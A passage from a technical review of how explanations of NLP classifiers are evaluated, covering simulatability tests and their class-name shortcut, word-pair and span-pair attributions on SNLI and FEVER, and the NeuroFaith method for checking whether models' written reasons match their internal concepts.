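In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues followed up this suspicion in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They repeated the ConSim experiments with new classifiers and found broadly the same ranking of methods, with sparse autoencoders, ICA and a variant of NMF above no explanation, and PCA and SVD near the bottom. They then extended the test to word scores and written reasons, using six datasets and four simulators with 8 to 15 billion parameters.

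For each kind of explanation, the comparison used the method that ranked highest with the Qwen simulator: a sparse autoencoder for concepts, LIME for word scores, and Qwen3.5-2B for written reasons. Qwen3.5-2B was separate from the classifier, so its reasons were not the classifier's own account of its predictions.

Concepts, word scores and written reasons all did little to improve the simulators' accuracy. With Qwen, Gemma and Phi, average accuracy was about 64% to 68% whether or not the prompt had an explanation. Concepts generally added one to three percentage points. Word scores helped significantly only with Qwen, and written reasons did not help reliably with any of these three simulators. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with every kind of explanation, and the drop was significant in four of five comparisons. Among ten methods for scoring words, no two differed significantly, so these results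 don't show that LIME is better than SHAP or integrated gradients.

The 2026 study attributes the small gains to a shortcut, in which the simulator solves the classification task from its own knowledge. Several results support this:

- With only the task description and class names, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors without having seen any of its predictions.
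- Adding examples or explanations left most answers unchanged. Answers under different prompts agreed 77% to 90% of the time.
- On IMDB, simulators matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time. With no examples to learn from, they matched the true label over 90% of the time, with or without concepts.
- For a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, SVD's main concept for "dentist" was about professors and scholarships, while the sparse autoencoder's was about dentistry and teeth. The two methods had the same average accuracy, 71.2%.

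Telling the simulators to imitate a classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most on a dataset with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators had more trouble finding the answer themselves. Poché and colleagues note that these results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations. The explanations might instead contain little useful information, although this would have to be true of all three kinds.

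Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but creates another, which the 2026 study demonstrated by adding a baseline whose concepts are just the class names. If the classifier labels a text "surgeon", the baseline's explanation is the concept "surgeon", which reveals nothing about how the classifier works. With real class names in the prompt, this baseline's score differed from that of no explanation by only 0.2 points. With hidden names, it beat every method, scoring 2.2 points above the sparse autoencoder and 13.8 above no explanation, because its concepts let the simulator match "Class 0" to "surgeon".

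This weakens the 2025 ranking, because explanations helped there only when class names were hidden. The concept whose top words include "attorneys" and "lawyers", for example, would identify a hidden "attorney" class almost as well as its name. NMF may have come first partly because its concepts resemble class names more closely.

For future tests, the 2026 study recommends oversampling the classifier's errors and including a baseline that reveals the class names. It also recommends using several simulators, preferably more capable ones, running enough random seeds for stable results, and reporting effect sizes as well as significance. The tasks should be new or difficult enough that a simulator cannot solve them from prior knowledge. The simulators in the study did not use step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

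Both studies use only datasets of single texts. A sentence-pair version could usefully test an entailment model that relies on word overlap. Given the RTE example about Slovenia, a simulator that solves the task itself would answer "not entailed", while one that had learned about the overlap would predict the model's mistaken "entailed". An explanation should therefore raise the score if it reveals this shortcut, but not if it only names the topic.

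### Word pairs and span pairs

Some attribution methods score combinations of words across the two sentences, which seems closer to what a sentence-pair explanation needs. For "The Senate passed the bill" and "The Senate rejected the bill", a single-word method might highlight "rejected", a word-pair method might link "passed" with "rejected", and a span-pair method might link "passed the bill" with "rejected the bill".

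*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared the three types on two sentence-pair tasks. SNLI tests entailment, and in FEVER a model judges a claim against evidence. The thesis on varied explanations reprints this study as a chapter.

They built all three types from Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients. The Shapley score of a word pair, for example, measures how much one word contributes when the other is present, averaged over both directions. To form span pairs, an algorithm treats the words as points in a network, uses the pair scores as connection strengths, and looks for tightly connected groups. Within each sentence, neighbouring words from the same group form a span.

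Two measures test faithfulness. If T is the set of words in the top-ranked parts of an explanation, and f is the model's predicted label, then

comprehensiveness = share of cases in which f(input without T) ≠ f(input)

sufficiency = share of cases in which f(T alone) = f(input)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both averages over inputs and over different sizes of T. A mask replaces each missing word. The example counts towards comprehensiveness if masking "passed" and "rejected" changes the prediction from "contradiction", and towards sufficiency if the model still predicts "contradiction" from those two words alone.

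A span pair contains more words than a single-word explanation, which would give it an unfair advantage when the test removes words. Sun and colleagues therefore removed the same number of words for each type of explanation. If the top three span pairs contain nine different words, the test also removes nine words for the other two types.

Two models (BERT and BART), two datasets and three scoring techniques gave twelve comparisons. Single words had the highest comprehensiveness in seven and word pairs in five, so span pairs never came first. Span pairs had the best sufficiency in seven and single words in three, possibly because a span includes words that do not affect the prediction when removed but provide useful context when the model sees nothing else. But on FEVER, word pairs and span pairs had trouble beating randomly chosen words on sufficiency.

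The sufficiency result is also less certain because the published descriptions conflict. The formula counts preserved predictions, so a higher score is better, but the captions of the detailed charts say that lower is better.

Neither measure tests whether the model actually compared the words that an explanation links. An explanation that links "passed" with "rejected" and "Senate" with "Senate" removes the same words as one that links "passed" with "Senate" and "Senate" with "rejected", so both get the same score. A direct test would check whether the effect of each word depends on the other:

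interaction = s(both) − s(without the first) − s(without the second) + s(neither)

where s is the model's score for a label. If the contradiction score is 4 with both verbs, and 0.5 when either or both are missing, the interaction is 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.5. If each verb simply added 2 points on its own, the interaction would be 0.

Sun and colleagues also measured how well the explanations agreed with links people had marked between the two texts. The table gives the average precision of the best of the three scoring techniques, with random pairs for comparison.

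| Model and dataset | Word pairs: best | Word pairs: random | Span pairs: best | Span pairs: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 37.0% | 23.4% | 57.4% | 33.8% |
| BERT, FEVER | 21.3% | 10.2% | 28.1% | 19.3% |
| BART, SNLI | 35.2% | 13.8% | 47.3% | 28.3% |
| BART, FEVER | 10.5% | 8.6% | 22.9% | 16.8% |

Span pairs agreed best with people, but this is evidence of plausibility only. The highest figure, 57.4%, for example, comes from attention weights between words in BERT's last layer. Those weights affect only the words' final embeddings, which BERT's prediction head does not use. The linked words may still matter to the prediction, but these attention weights cannot have influenced it.

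In a further test, Sun and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first model's answers from inputs with the explanations marked in the text. Span pairs helped most in nine of twelve comparisons, by up to 7.9 points of F1. Unlike in ConSim, the second model also received explanations for the test inputs. The choice of highlighted words can reveal the answer, although Sun and colleagues argue that providing these explanations is safe because they contain only words from the input. For example, always highlighting the first word for "entailment" and the last word for "contradiction" would make those two predictions easy to guess without explaining them.

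### Checking a model's own reasons

Users can also ask a model that generates text to explain its answer in words. These written reasons are easy to read and can describe relations that a topic or a word score cannot, such as two sentences giving different dates.

The same thesis includes a method for making written explanations more faithful, in which highlighted words, word pairs or span pairs guide a model as it learns to write them. Researchers test faithfulness by inserting a word into the input. If the prediction changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word. On entailment examples, highlighting word pairs and span pairs improved faithfulness more than highlighting single words did, but single words worked best on a task where a model picks the more sensible of two statements. The entailment result is some evidence that links between sentences are useful for explaining entailment,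 although it comes from a model trained to write explanations, not a fine-tuned BERT classifier.

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, use concepts to check written reasons that a model gives for its own answers. For classification, the method works as follows:

1. The model labels a text and then writes an explanation of its answer.
2. A second language model picks out the concepts that the explanation mentions, choosing from a fixed list.
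3. For each concept, the method estimates a direction by subtracting the average embedding of texts without the concept from that of texts with it.
4. It subtracts this direction from the model's internal vectors at increasing strengths and records the probability of the original answer.

The slope of a straight line fitted to these probabilities measures the concept's importance. If the probability of "business" falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.70 as the strength rises from 0 to 1, the slope is −0.2. An explanation's faithfulness is the share of its concepts that count as important.

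In the published formulas, a concept counts as important if the slope is positive. But removing a concept that supports the answer should lower the probability, as in this example, so the sign is probably a notation error. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign, because the formulas as printed would reward explanations for naming concepts that count against the answer.

The table gives the average faithfulness of explanations for correct and incorrect answers on news articles (AG News) and legal clauses (Ledgar).

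| Model | AG News: correct | AG News: incorrect | Ledgar: correct | Ledgar: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

Explanations of correct answers were more faithful in six of eight comparisons, often by a small margin. The largest Gemma model did not have the most faithful explanations on either dataset.

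A baseline with randomly chosen concepts would make these percentages easier to interpret. The method ignores slopes that are not statistically significant, but even a tiny effect could pass this test because a model's probability usually changes smoothly with the strength of the subtraction. If random concepts raised the probability as often as they lowered it, up to half of them could count as important. Gemma's scores of 53% to 59% for correct answers on Ledgar would then be only slightly better than chance.

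The score also does not penalize omissions. Suppose removing "word overlap" would lower the probability of "entailed" by 0.5, and removing "politics" would lower it by 0.01. An explanation that mentions only "politics" could score 100%, because its one concept has an effect, even though it leaves out the main reason. Checking whether the concepts with the largest effects appear in the explanation would reveal such omissions.

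Bhan and colleagues also tested questions that require two steps, such as naming the country of the director of the film *Persona*. They checked whether the person named in the explanation, Ingmar Bergman, could be decoded from the model's internal vectors. For correct answers, this succeeded 48% to 69% of the time, depending on the model. Decoding the name shows that the information was present, but it is weaker evidence that the model used the information than if removing it had changed the answer.

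None of these tasks requires a judgement about two sentences, and a BERT classifier does not generate explanations to check. Applying the method to entailment would require a text-generating model, a list of relational concepts such as "the second sentence is more specific", and sentence pairs labelled for each concept and matched for word overlap.
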